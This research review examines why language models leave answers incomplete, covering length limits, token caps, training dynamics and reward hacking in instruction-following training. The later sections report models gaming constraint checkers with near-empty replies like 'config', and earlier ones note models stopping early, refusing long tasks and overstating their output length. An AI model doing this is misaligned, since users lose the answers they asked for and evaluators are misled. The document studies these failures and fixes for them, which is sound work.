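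Omissions on realistic tasks also rise steeply as the input gets longer. In work by Liu and colleagues on translating C programs to Rust, cited in Kutomanov's November paper, GPT-4o left out substantial fragments from 1.67% of excerpts shorter than 200 lines and 47.4% of those about 700 lines long. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, found a similar pattern when one prompt contained many items to process, such as film reviews. Performance fell slightly with 20 to 100 items and collapsed with more. A model that does well on a short sample of someone's work may therefore do badly on the whole of it.

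### Requested length and unfinished tasks

A requested word count is easier to check than content. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on requests for 16 to 8,192 words, phrased as an exact length, a maximum or a minimum. They first calculated the deviation D, which is the difference between the actual and requested lengths divided by the requested length. For exact lengths, the score is then:

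- 100 × e^(5D) if the response is too short
- 100 × e^(−2D) if it is too long

A response 10% too short scores 61, and one 10% too long scores 82. Short responses lose more points because a user can cut extra text but can't use missing text. Ma and Liu's 326-word essay would score 3.

When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60, and the best, o3-mini, scored 75.4. GPT-4o scored 97.0 when the length was a maximum but only 72.6 when it was a minimum, so it usually erred by writing too little. No model consistently scored above 40 on exact lengths of 4,096 words or more. At a target of 8,192 words, more than 10% of responses on average used what Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call "lazy strategies", such as stopping early or refusing. Models that fell short of a long target typically overestimated the length of their text when asked to state it. The models date from early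 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Evidence about agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, is harder to interpret. Kutomanov's November paper describes an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who merged the requirements of every step of a task into one instruction. Agents failed to solve nine of 25 tasks within the original turn limit. This doesn't show how often agents stop early, because an agent that runs out of turns was cut off. To measure early stopping, researchers would need to count the runs in which an agent declared the task finished, then check how many of those tasks were incomplete.

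### Responses that the software cut off

Ordinary responses can be incomplete because a token limit cut them off. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, analysed 6,475 stored responses to questions about brands. In one subset, 83.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 2.2% of GPT-5.2's. The collection software had capped every response at 1,024 tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash usually hit the cap. Many of those answers might have been complete with a higher cap, so the 83.1% figure doesn't show how often the model itself leaves an answer unfinished.

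GPT-5.2 had a less visible problem under the same cap. It returned 136 empty responses, which an earlier version of the analysis counted as answers that named no brand. Excluding them also distorts the results, because it removes many of the hardest cases and makes the model look more reliable than it was. The empty responses were concentrated on prompts that call for long answers, where GPT-5.2's non-empty answers had a median length of 4,104 characters, compared with 2,654 on other prompts. Empty outputs also affected GPT-5.2's omission score in Gringras's medical test.

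A token cap can also distort comparisons between languages. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, capped most of their models at 1,000 or 2,000 tokens and found that some responses, mostly in Norwegian, ended mid-sentence. Norwegian text takes more tokens per word than English, so the same cap allows fewer words.

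The remedy is to record why each response ended. The software that serves a model normally returns a stop reason with the text, showing whether the model ended the response itself, reached the token limit or triggered a filter. Without it, researchers have to guess from the text. Żatuchin judged completeness by a response's last character. In a subset about Christmas gifts, 9.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers were incomplete under the main rule, compared with 39.4% under a stricter rule that also counted answers ending in a colon or closing formatting marks as incomplete.

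If a response hit the output token limit, researchers should rerun the prompt with a higher limit before they count an omission. A normal stop reason shows only that the model ended the response itself, so someone still has to compare the text with the request to see whether the answer is complete.

### What rates can be stated for current models

Some rates for 2026 models are fairly reliable, but only for the tests that produced them. GPT-5.5 includes nearly every word from a list of 500, but it fails most prompts that combine seven of Vasileva's constraints. For open-ended questions, the closest figure to a general omission rate comes from the study by Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29.2% of checklist items. That figure depends on what the checklist writers chose to include, and developers have released newer models since.

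None of these studies measures how often models leave part of an everyday request undone. Measuring this would take a random sample of real conversations, a list of what each user needed, and a record of why each response ended. Researchers outside the companies that run the models rarely have such data. The result would also apply only to the model versions in the sample.

A single average can hide a fault that affects only some prompts, like the one OpenAI described in 2023. Suppose a model left 40% of long coding requests unfinished but only 2% of all other requests, and long coding requests made up 5% of the total. The overall rate would be 3.9%, which looks tolerable, but a programmer who mainly sent long coding requests would get an unfinished answer about 40% of the time.

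## What in training teaches a model to stop early?

A language model ends its response by producing a stop token, a special token that the user never sees. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including the stop token. Apart from responses that hit a token limit, an answer ends too soon because the stop token was too probable too early. Training sets that probability, first through example responses and then through rewards.

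### How a chance of stopping becomes a length

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that choosing among all tokens at once is equivalent to first choosing whether to stop and, if not, then choosing which token to write. Researchers can therefore study stopping on its own.

Let hₜ be the probability of stopping at token t, given that the response has got that far. A response passes n tokens only if it doesn't stop at any of them:

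P(length > n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

If a model has a 1/50 chance of ending its response at each token, about 2% of its responses run past 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words of English. If the chance is 1/300, about 51% do.

In real text, the chance of stopping is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and jumps where a sentence or list ends, so a response's length depends on the chance at those few points. If the chance is 30% at each sentence end, 17% of responses get past the fifth sentence, compared with 59% if it is 10%.

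In supervised training, the first stage of instruction tuning, the model receives a penalty for each example response: the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that response, stop token included. Suppose that a share f of the examples end at a certain kind of point, such as after one sentence in reply to a certain kind of question, and the rest continue. The part of the average penalty that depends on stopping is:

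−f log h − (1 − f) log(1 − h)

The penalty is smallest when h, the model's probability of stopping at a given point, equals f, the fraction of similar examples that stop there. If 70 of 100 similar examples end after the first sentence, training pulls the probability of stopping there towards 70%. The penalty doesn't depend on whether those 70 answers were complete. The model learns to stop when an answer is complete only if the examples do so and it can distinguish, from the prompt, which requests need more.

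The point above is mathematical, but it takes experiments to show whether real training data has made models stop too early, and that evidence is less clear.

### Short reference answers in instruction data

Researchers built some early instruction datasets by writing instructions for existing academic datasets, which covered tasks such as classifying reviews or answering factual questions. The reference answers were often a label, a name or a single line. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) compares two collections of this kind, SuperNI and Flan V2, with ShareGPT, which contains real users' prompts and various models' replies. On average, ShareGPT's replies were about nine times as long as SuperNI's answers and eleven times as long as Flan V2's.

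A training example that answers "Is this review positive or negative?" with one word is fine on its own, because one word is a complete answer. Such examples cause problems when the model can't distinguish requests for a label from requests for an explanation.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, replied "yes" when a user showed it a picture and asked, "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail". Its training data mixed conversational replies with short answers taken from academic tests.

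Liu, Li and colleagues blame two features of InstructBLIP's training for its short answers. First, prompts in a bare question-and-answer format did not specify how long the answer should be. If, say, 80% of the examples in that format end after one word, then by the derivation above, the model has a near 80% chance of stopping after the first word on any question that looks similar. Second, InstructBLIP's developers trained only a small component that passes image information to the language model, and left the language model itself unchanged. Liu, Li and colleagues suspect this component was too limited to control answer length.

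For their own model, LLaVA-1.5, they trained the language model as well and added a sentence to the short-answer questions: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The model could then associate one-word answers with that sentence instead of with questions in general. They added the ingredients one at a time:

| Training data for the 7B model | MME (yes/no questions) | MM-Vet (natural conversation) |
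|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Short-answer questions added | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| Format sentence added as well | 1323.8 | 26.3 |

The format sentence clearly helped on yes/no questions, but the conversation score, which the short-answer data had not lowered, fell slightly. The experiment therefore shows that an explicit format sentence helps a model give short answers when a test requires them. The lack of such a sentence plausibly made InstructBLIP terse, but this is an inference, because the study did not retrain InstructBLIP with clearer prompts.

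### The longest examples in the data

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight leading models for articles of up to 30,000 words. None wrote much more than about 2,000, even though no response hit a token limit. The researchers suspected that the models had hardly ever seen a longer response during instruction tuning.

To test this, they trained one base model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a set of 180,000 chat examples, each leaving out responses above a different length.

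| Longest response kept | Share of the data kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The second and third versions differ by less than 2% of the examples, yet the longest output doubled, so the amount of data is unlikely to have caused the change. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 examples with much longer responses, the trained models could write more than 10,000 words. The models evidently had the ability already, and the earlier examples had limited the length of their responses. A model that learns from another model's responses inherits the same limit, which may be why so many models shared it.

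However, the filter removed both long responses and the requests that called for them, so the experiment can't separate a habit of stopping early from a lack of practice with requests for long articles.

Later work has mostly built on this result. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) repeats the explanation, notes that responses over 2,000 words make up only about 0.1% of chat training data, and emphasizes the quality of the long examples over their number. The 2,000-word limit is out of date for the best models, since GPT-5.5's longest reports in Arize's keyword test must have run to thousands of words.

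A limit of this kind explains why a model asked for a 5,000-word article delivers 1,800 words. It doesn't explain the 13-word reply about the meeting minutes, which is far shorter than the limit in any of the three versions. Omissions in short answers depend on how often the examples stop early, which Bai and colleagues did not vary separately, though they found that average length rose with maximum length at every length they requested.

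### Training on responses alone

If instruction tuning mostly teaches what responses look like, including where they end, a model should learn much of that from responses alone. Two groups tested this in 2024 with response tuning, which trains a model on example responses without the instructions.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses, each paired with an empty instruction. An LLM judge compared this model's answers with those of a normally instruction-tuned version, adjusting for length. The response-tuned model won 43.3% of its comparisons and the base model won 2.4%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

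The base model had apparently already learned which response belongs to which instruction. Given an instruction, it assigned a higher probability to the right response than to one for another instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did. But it did not tend to produce responses of that kind.

The way training answers end seems to carry over especially well to unrelated prompts. Hewitt and colleagues trained a model only on solutions to school maths problems, all of which end with four hash marks and a number. The model still gave ordinary prose answers to most other requests, but it tended to end them in the same way.

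Another experiment combined three handwritten rules with a base model without further training. The first rule steadily raises the score of the stop token as the response gets longer, the second discourages repetition, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 words. Together they raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing the stop-token rule cut it to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the others caused. This is direct experimental evidence that the chance of stopping affects the quality of a response. In this case the rule made the model stop sooner and its answers improved, so early stopping is a fault only when the answer is still incomplete.

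Training a model on responses alone, called response tuning, teaches it to answer, but pairing the responses with instructions teaches it to answer more of what was asked. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, checked 500 instructions, each broken down into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after normal instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 79% and 74%.

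Some missed requirements are about format. In one example, the user wanted exam questions with keywords in brackets after each one, and the response-tuned model put the keywords before the question. If these two models are typical, the five- to eight-point gap is therefore an upper limit on the extra omissions.

### Base models that stop even earlier

Cheng, Tian and Xu found that instruction-tuned models generally wrote more than their base versions. They compared the two versions of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B) on maths, coding, sentence completion and story writing, and collected 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task.

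Base models often fell into what Cheng, Tian and Xu call "completion traps". One prompt describes Clara, a student with too much to do, and asks for a creative solution to her problem. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B replied only, "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?" That is a reasonable next sentence, and the text could easily end there, but it doesn't help Clara. Some coding prompts ended with the mark that closes a block of code, and base models frequently returned nothing, probably because documents often end after that mark. The researchers had to remove it to get usable answers.

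The same base models also ran on too long. Up to 4.3% of their responses reached the 4,000-token cap, depending on the model and task, compared with at most 0.12% for the tuned versions. This is consistent with Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a rule that encourages stopping helps. A base model's response ends wherever a document might plausibly have ended, which may be after one sentence or ten pages. Instruction tuning narrows this range and moves it towards the lengths of the example responses, so it can make answers longer or shorter depending on the examples.

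Cheng, Tian and Xu acknowledge that the comparison is descriptive. The tuned models had gone through several kinds of training, and the study doesn't show which one lengthened their responses.

### Rewards that favour length, and rewards that ignore it

The later, reward-based stage of instruction tuning makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more probable. Those tokens include the stop token, so rewarding a short response also makes the model more likely to stop at the same point.

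Training on scores from human preferences, or from a model that imitates them, often encourages longer responses. Cheng, Tian and Xu cite earlier research in which longer responses tended to get higher preference scores and training on those scores made models wordier. LLM judges can share this bias. These findings don't show a preference for fuller coverage, since padding also makes a response longer, but they do count against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to be brief.

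Many developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards the model when its response passes an automatic check. If the check looks only at the final answer, the rest of the response doesn't affect the reward, and the model sometimes stops writing it. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Responses quickly got shorter when only the answer was rewarded, but stayed about as long as the base model's when format was rewarded too. Both versions ended up about equally accurate.

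*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a more extreme case: responses shrank almost to nothing under a standard method. Under the paper's own reward, which also scores the reasoning, they grew without limit when there was no length penalty.

The habit can spread to requests that need full answers. *Vero* (2026), which introduces a set of models for questions about images, tested training without any open-ended prompts. The model became terse on every kind of query, and its score for captioning and instruction following fell from 64.8 to 26.8. Including open-ended tasks scored by an LLM judge fixed this. The result is the closest parallel in reward training to InstructBLIP's "yes", and the evidence is stronger because *Vero* changed the training mixture and measured the effect.

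### Length penalties

Some developers make brevity part of the reward because long responses are slow and expensive. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula, where |o| is the number of tokens in the response and γ is a small constant:

- R = 1 − γ|o| if the answer is correct
- R = 0 if it is not

Suppose a user asks which of two loans costs less overall, and why. Response A names the right loan in 20 tokens, while response B names it and explains the fees in 200. An automatic check that looks only for the name gives both a score of 1. Subtracting a length penalty of γ = 0.001 per token lowers A's score to 0.98 and B's to 0.80. A scores higher even though it omits the explanation the user asked for, because the formula doesn't reward explanations.

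The effect can be larger than these numbers suggest. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each one gets an advantage A, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

With only the two loan responses in the group, the mean reward is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so the short response has an advantage of +1 and the complete one −1. Training then makes the complete response less probable, although it is correct. Making γ ten times smaller leaves these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the gap between the rewards. If the group also contains a wrong answer with a reward of 0, the advantages become about +0.91 for the short response, +0.49 for the complete one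 and −1.39 for the wrong one. Training now encourages both correct responses, but the incomplete one nearly twice as much. The pressure towards brevity is therefore strongest on easy prompts, where every response passes the check.

Not every length penalty works like this. The one in *Vero* begins only near the maximum length. If L is the maximum and B is the size of a buffer below it, the penalty is:

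- 0 up to L − B tokens
- (|o| − (L − B)) / B beyond that

With a maximum of 8,192 tokens and *Vero*'s buffer of 2,048, a response of 7,168 tokens loses 0.5. The penalty doesn't apply to either loan response, so it discourages rambling without favouring A over B.

A limit on response length during training can penalize long responses even if the reward doesn't include length. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) trained a model with GRPO and a short token limit, and the model's responses became much shorter. The limit cut off some responses before the final answer, so they scored zero. About 29% of the responses that had been correct were marked wrong once truncated, mostly because they had lost just the final answer or the closing steps.

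### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO can also favour short correct answers without any penalty or limit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace this to one term in its formula. Leaving aside a safeguard that limits the size of each update, GRPO maximizes an average over the group in which every token of a response carries this weight:

A / |o|

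If the two loan responses are scored again with no length penalty, in a group with two wrong responses, both correct responses have an advantage of +1. Each token has a weight of 1/20, or 0.05, in the 20-token response and 1/200, or 0.005, in the 200-token response. If both begin with the same 19 tokens, then at the twentieth token training encourages stopping ten times as strongly as it encourages going on to explain.

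The formula favours short answers when the model is right but long ones when it is wrong. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, the short response gets −0.05 per token and the long one −0.005, so training discourages the long one less.

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Every token then has weight R − mean, which is +0.5 for both correct responses in the example, so stopping no longer has an advantage over continuing. They also found the division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't contain it.

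Their experiment confirms the argument only for wrong answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, as predicted. The formula implies that GRPO shortens correct answers, but they did not measure this separately, and responses in their runs got longer overall under both methods. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds indirect support. With a similar training method, a model that learned from both correct and incorrect responses wrote more than one that learned only from correct ones.

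The bias may also be small in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct and incorrect responses roughly balance each other within a GRPO update, so dividing by length matters little there, though it matters more in a variant called GSPO. It also predicts that accurate models will drift towards shorter responses and inaccurate ones towards longer responses. If so, dividing by length would shorten answers most on tasks that a model already does well.

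### Does training for shorter reasoning thin the final answer?

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before the final answer, and much of the work on length penalties aims to shorten that reasoning. But the formula above counts every token, so a model can also lower its penalty by shortening the answer. The saving is small, since halving a 200-token answer that follows 5,000 tokens of reasoning cuts the total by only about 2%. However, if the reward for correctness depends only on the result, such as a number in a box, cutting the explanation around it doesn't reduce that reward.

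Studies from 2026 show that reasoning can often be much shorter with little loss of accuracy. *LACONIC* (2026) cut one small model's responses by 52% with virtually no loss of accuracy on maths problems, and another's by 71% with a loss of about two points. But *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tested penalties of three strengths, and the stronger ones lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole response gave noticeably lower accuracy than one aimed at the least useful steps.

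Rewarding brevity doesn't always keep responses short. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a reward for brevity first shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning without making the model less accurate, but the reasoning grew longer again later in training, mainly in incorrect responses.

All of these studies score whether the result is correct. Even LACONIC's tests outside mathematics use general-knowledge and law-school-admission questions with a single correct answer, so a model could leave out every explanation and still get the same score.

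*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give responses about 30% shorter, with a one-point drop in accuracy. In one example, a trained version states the final answer without summarizing the reasoning behind it. One would expect shorter responses to leave out such explanation, but a single example can't show how often they do.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) counted the words in the final answers of several Qwen3 models, excluding the reasoning, with the reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the median answer was 16 words longer for the smallest model and about the same length or slightly shorter for the larger ones. Averages rose by 11 to 67 words because a few answers became much longer. The length of a typical final answer doesn't seem to depend much on whether the model reasons first. But training a model to reason less is different from switching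 reasoning off in a finished model, because only training can change how likely the model is to stop at a given point in the answer.

The claim that training for shorter reasoning makes final answers less complete remains an inference from how the rewards work, because none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would train the same model with and without a length penalty, then score only the final answers to open-ended requests, leaving out the reasoning, against a list of what each answer should contain.

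## Why can a response pass every instruction check without answering the request?

Many tests of instruction following attach constraints to a request, such as a word limit, and use a program to check whether the response meets them. The program doesn't check whether the response answers the request. A reward that checks only the final answer to a maths problem has a similar gap, because it lets a model drop the rest of the response.

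The best-known test of this kind is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* to avoid the need for human graders or LLM judges. They chose 25 kinds of constraint that a short program can verify, such as a word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Most of the 541 prompts combine an ordinary request with one to three of these constraints, and the researchers removed combinations that made no sense.

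For each constraint, the program returns true or false without checking whether the response answers the request. Under the strict rule, the response must pass exactly as written. Under the loose rule, the program also tests the response with its first line, its last line, and its bold and italic marks removed in every combination, and accepts it if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. This stops a response from failing only because it opened with "Sure, here it is:".

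In one IFEval example, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, in fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives all three facts (John Gamgee, London, 1876). But IFEval's program only counts the words, so a reply with the wrong name, or one that just said "hello", would also pass.

Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, tried a baseline that gives the same meaningless reply, such as "AAA", to every prompt. It scored 17.55 out of 100 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. "AAA" passes some checks because it contains no commas and is within any word limit. The score is low because many other constraints require something to be present. A model has to meet those constraints too to score well, but it can do so without answering the request.

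By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraints. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, most of which they added to real requests from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The new constraints are harder; one requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. But IFBench checks responses the same way, and its main score still doesn't measure whether they answer the request.

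### Five numbers and no explanation

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave current models IFBench requests with and without the added constraints. They measured constraint satisfaction as the percentage of responses that pass IFBench's program under the loose rule. To measure response quality, LLM judges scored from 1 to 10 how well each response answers the request, apart from the added constraints.

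DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request, given without a constraint, with a substantive explanation that three judges scored 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program checking the constraint counted five numbers and passed the response, but the judges scored it 2.00. The constraint didn't force the model to drop the explanation, since an explanation can easily include five numbers. The first response also showed that the model could explain the subject.

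All the models in this comparison answered well without constraints and worse with them, and those that satisfied the most constraints tended to lose the most quality. A ranking by constraint satisfaction can therefore put a model near the top partly because it neglects the request. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used model comparison site, assesses instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score.

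### When the check becomes the reward

A program that checks constraints can also supply a training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues call this IF-RLVR, which is RLVR applied to instruction following. In the version that Yoon and colleagues tested, the reward is a simple fraction:

reward = constraints passed / constraints in the prompt

A full answer and an empty one earn the same reward if they satisfy the same constraints. Training on this reward encourages reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

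Yoon and colleagues trained three models on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B both with and without a reasoning mode, and Tülu 3 8B only without one. Across these five settings, constraint satisfaction rose on average from 26.98 to 44.93. Response quality fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96. The responses of Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning shrank from an average of 485 tokens to 152.

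Some of the resulting responses barely answer the request. One user wanted an explanation of a Python function, with no word repeated more than five times. Before training, the model explained the function in three sentences, passed the check and scored 7 for quality. After training, it replied with the single word "config", which also passed but scored 1. Another user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four terms with the right marks but defined none of them.

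The reward is the same for a full answer and an empty one if both meet the constraints. Training probably favours the empty one because many constraints are easier to meet in a short response. As with claims under strict fact-checking, each extra sentence is another chance to fail. Short responses therefore earn more reward on average, and training makes them more likely. The results fit this explanation. The untrained models struggled most with constraints about words, and training on these brought the largest gains in constraint satisfaction, the largest losses in quality and a marked drop in length.

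Other constraints can make responses longer. Pyatkin and colleagues show a model's response to a problem about the price of flowers. The prompt also required at least 972 words, four keywords, a fifth word used at least five times, and at least six highlighted passages. The response repeats the required words in bold over and over and never mentions flowers. Like "config", it omits the answer, so a minimum length would not prevent this failure.

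Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) also found in *LIFT* that training on the constraints published by Pyatkin and colleagues often leads to reward hacking. They built alternative training tasks that use a kind of checklist as the reward, with most of it depending on what the response has to contain. A response that meets every formatting constraint but has no meaningful content earns almost nothing. Training on these tasks was much less prone to reward hacking.

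### Declines among responses that pass

An average can hide where the loss of quality occurs. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training, so the worse answers there brought no gain on the check. It fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards. Some loss might be expected in that group, because the model has to give something up to meet a hard constraint.

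The "config" case belongs to this second group. A benchmark that reports only passes and failures would record no change at all.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OLMo 3, a family of openly released models whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. The earlier versions had just finished direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In all three before-and-after comparisons, the version after RLVR satisfied more constraints but had lower response quality.

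The OLMo 3 result shows that the problem can reach released models, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than the five training runs. OLMo 3's RLVR stage covered other tasks besides instruction following, and any of them could have lowered quality on these prompts. In the five runs, each model was compared with itself before and after training on the constraint reward alone.

Pyatkin and colleagues had already found a similar trade-off in Tülu 3 8B. Their training raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares responses to ordinary requests. Scores for knowledge and school maths changed little, which suggests the model could still answer but had become less likely to do so.

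### The term the reward leaves out

Bayes' rule gives a compact account of what is missing. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. A good model should give high probability to responses that suit both x and c. By Bayes' rule, that probability is:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

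The last term doesn't depend on the response, so it can't affect which response is best. The first term, log p(c | y, x), concerns whether the response meets the constraints, which the program checks. The second, log p(y | x), is high when the response is a likely reply to the request alone, but the IF-RLVR reward has no corresponding term.

If a program can check whether a response y meets a constraint c, the first term, p(c | y, x), is either 1 or 0. This term rules out responses that fail and scores all those that pass equally, so any ranking among them has to come from the second term. Without the second term, a reward gives "config" the same score as a three-sentence explanation when both pass.

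Yoon and colleagues estimated the missing term using a frozen copy of the model from before this training. They gave it the request without the constraints and averaged the log-probabilities it assigned to the response's tokens. For a request to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, the original model's answer averaged −1.25 per token, or a typical token probability of about 29%. The IF-RLVR model gave a one-sentence definition and then wrote, "Every sentence ends with an emoji." This response averaged −5.05, or about 0.6%, making it a much less likely reply to the request alone.

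Averaging over tokens is an important departure from the derivation. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so log p(y | x) is a sum over tokens. A strange 20-token reply that averages −5 per token has a total of −100, while a sensible 200-token reply that averages −1.25 has a total of −250, so the strange reply would score higher under the exact term. Dividing by length removes this advantage, but Bayes' rule then motivates the method without strictly justifying it.

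### Why rewarding likelihood directly fails

To fix this, Yoon and colleagues added the missing term to the reward for Qwen3-1.7B, as a bonus that increased with the average likelihood of the response. Quality fell to 1.91, lower than with the constraint reward alone, and the average response grew to 1,677 tokens of mostly repeated text.

Repetition gave the model a second way to earn reward without answering, because it raises the average log-probability per token. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model gives a very high probability to its next appearance. Suppose a response has 100 ordinary tokens that average −1.5, followed by 900 repeated ones that average −0.1. The overall average is (−150 − 90) / 1,000, or −0.24, which is far higher than the −1.5 for the ordinary tokens alone.

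Yoon and colleagues' own method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a moderate likelihood instead of the highest possible one. Before training begins, the original model writes two responses to each prompt. It writes one with the constraints in view and one to the request alone. The frozen copy then scores both against the request alone. The first score, ℓ₀, sets a lower limit, and the second, ℓ₁, sets an upper limit. During training, a new response with an average log-probability of ℓ earns:

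- **ℓ below ℓ₀:** the fraction of constraints passed, with no bonus. The response suits the request less well than the original model's constrained answer did.
- **ℓ from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁:** the fraction of constraints passed, plus a bonus of 0.1 if the response passed at least one.
- **ℓ above ℓ₁:** nothing, even if every constraint passed. The response is more predictable than a natural answer with no constraints, which may be a sign of repetition.

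Suppose the limits for a prompt are −1.5 and −0.5, and three responses pass every constraint. A response like "config", with an average of −5, earns 1.0. A proper answer at −1.2 earns 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.3 earns 0. On some prompts the two limits are in the wrong order, so CALIF gives no bonus and only cancels the reward above ℓ₁.

A bonus as small as 0.1 could still matter in these runs because they used GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group. When every response in a group passes all its constraints, a bonus of 0.001 therefore has the same effect as one of 0.1. This probably explains why CALIF preserved quality at every bonus Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

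The results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning show what each part of the reward does.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only (IF-RLVR) | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
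| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower limit, the model learned to give very short answers again. Without the upper limit, its answers grew longer and somewhat worse.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, while quality stayed about level at 4.59. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared the two methods' responses side by side, CALIF won 78.1% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. Among responses that passed both before and after training, quality barely changed.

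However, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by only 7.66 points, less than half of IF-RLVR's 17.95. Some of the difference was presumably worthless, since it came from replies like "config". The KL penalty often used in RL training, which discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, did worse than CALIF. When Yoon and colleagues made that penalty strong enough to keep Qwen3-1.7B's quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose by less than one point.

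CALIF also measures whether a response's wording is about as likely as the original model's, not how much of the request it covers, so a single fluent sentence that leaves out half the request could pass. Both limits come from the original model, so if that model tended to leave things out, CALIF wouldn't detect it. CALIF is better at preventing new omissions than at correcting old ones, which fits the nearly unchanged quality scores.

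### Asking a judge about intent

A more direct fix is to have another model check whether the response answers the request. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a component called IntentCheck. An LLM judge reads the instruction with its strict formatting rules removed and decides whether the response fulfils it. The judge must fail any response that omits a required component. The model being trained earns a reward of 1 if its response passes IntentCheck and every other check, and 0 otherwise.

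To measure reward hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts and kept them out of training. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A model that returns the literal text "<<title>>" would pass a simple format check without writing a title. The hack rate is the percentage of trap prompts where the response matches at least one known trick.

Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with parts of the system removed:

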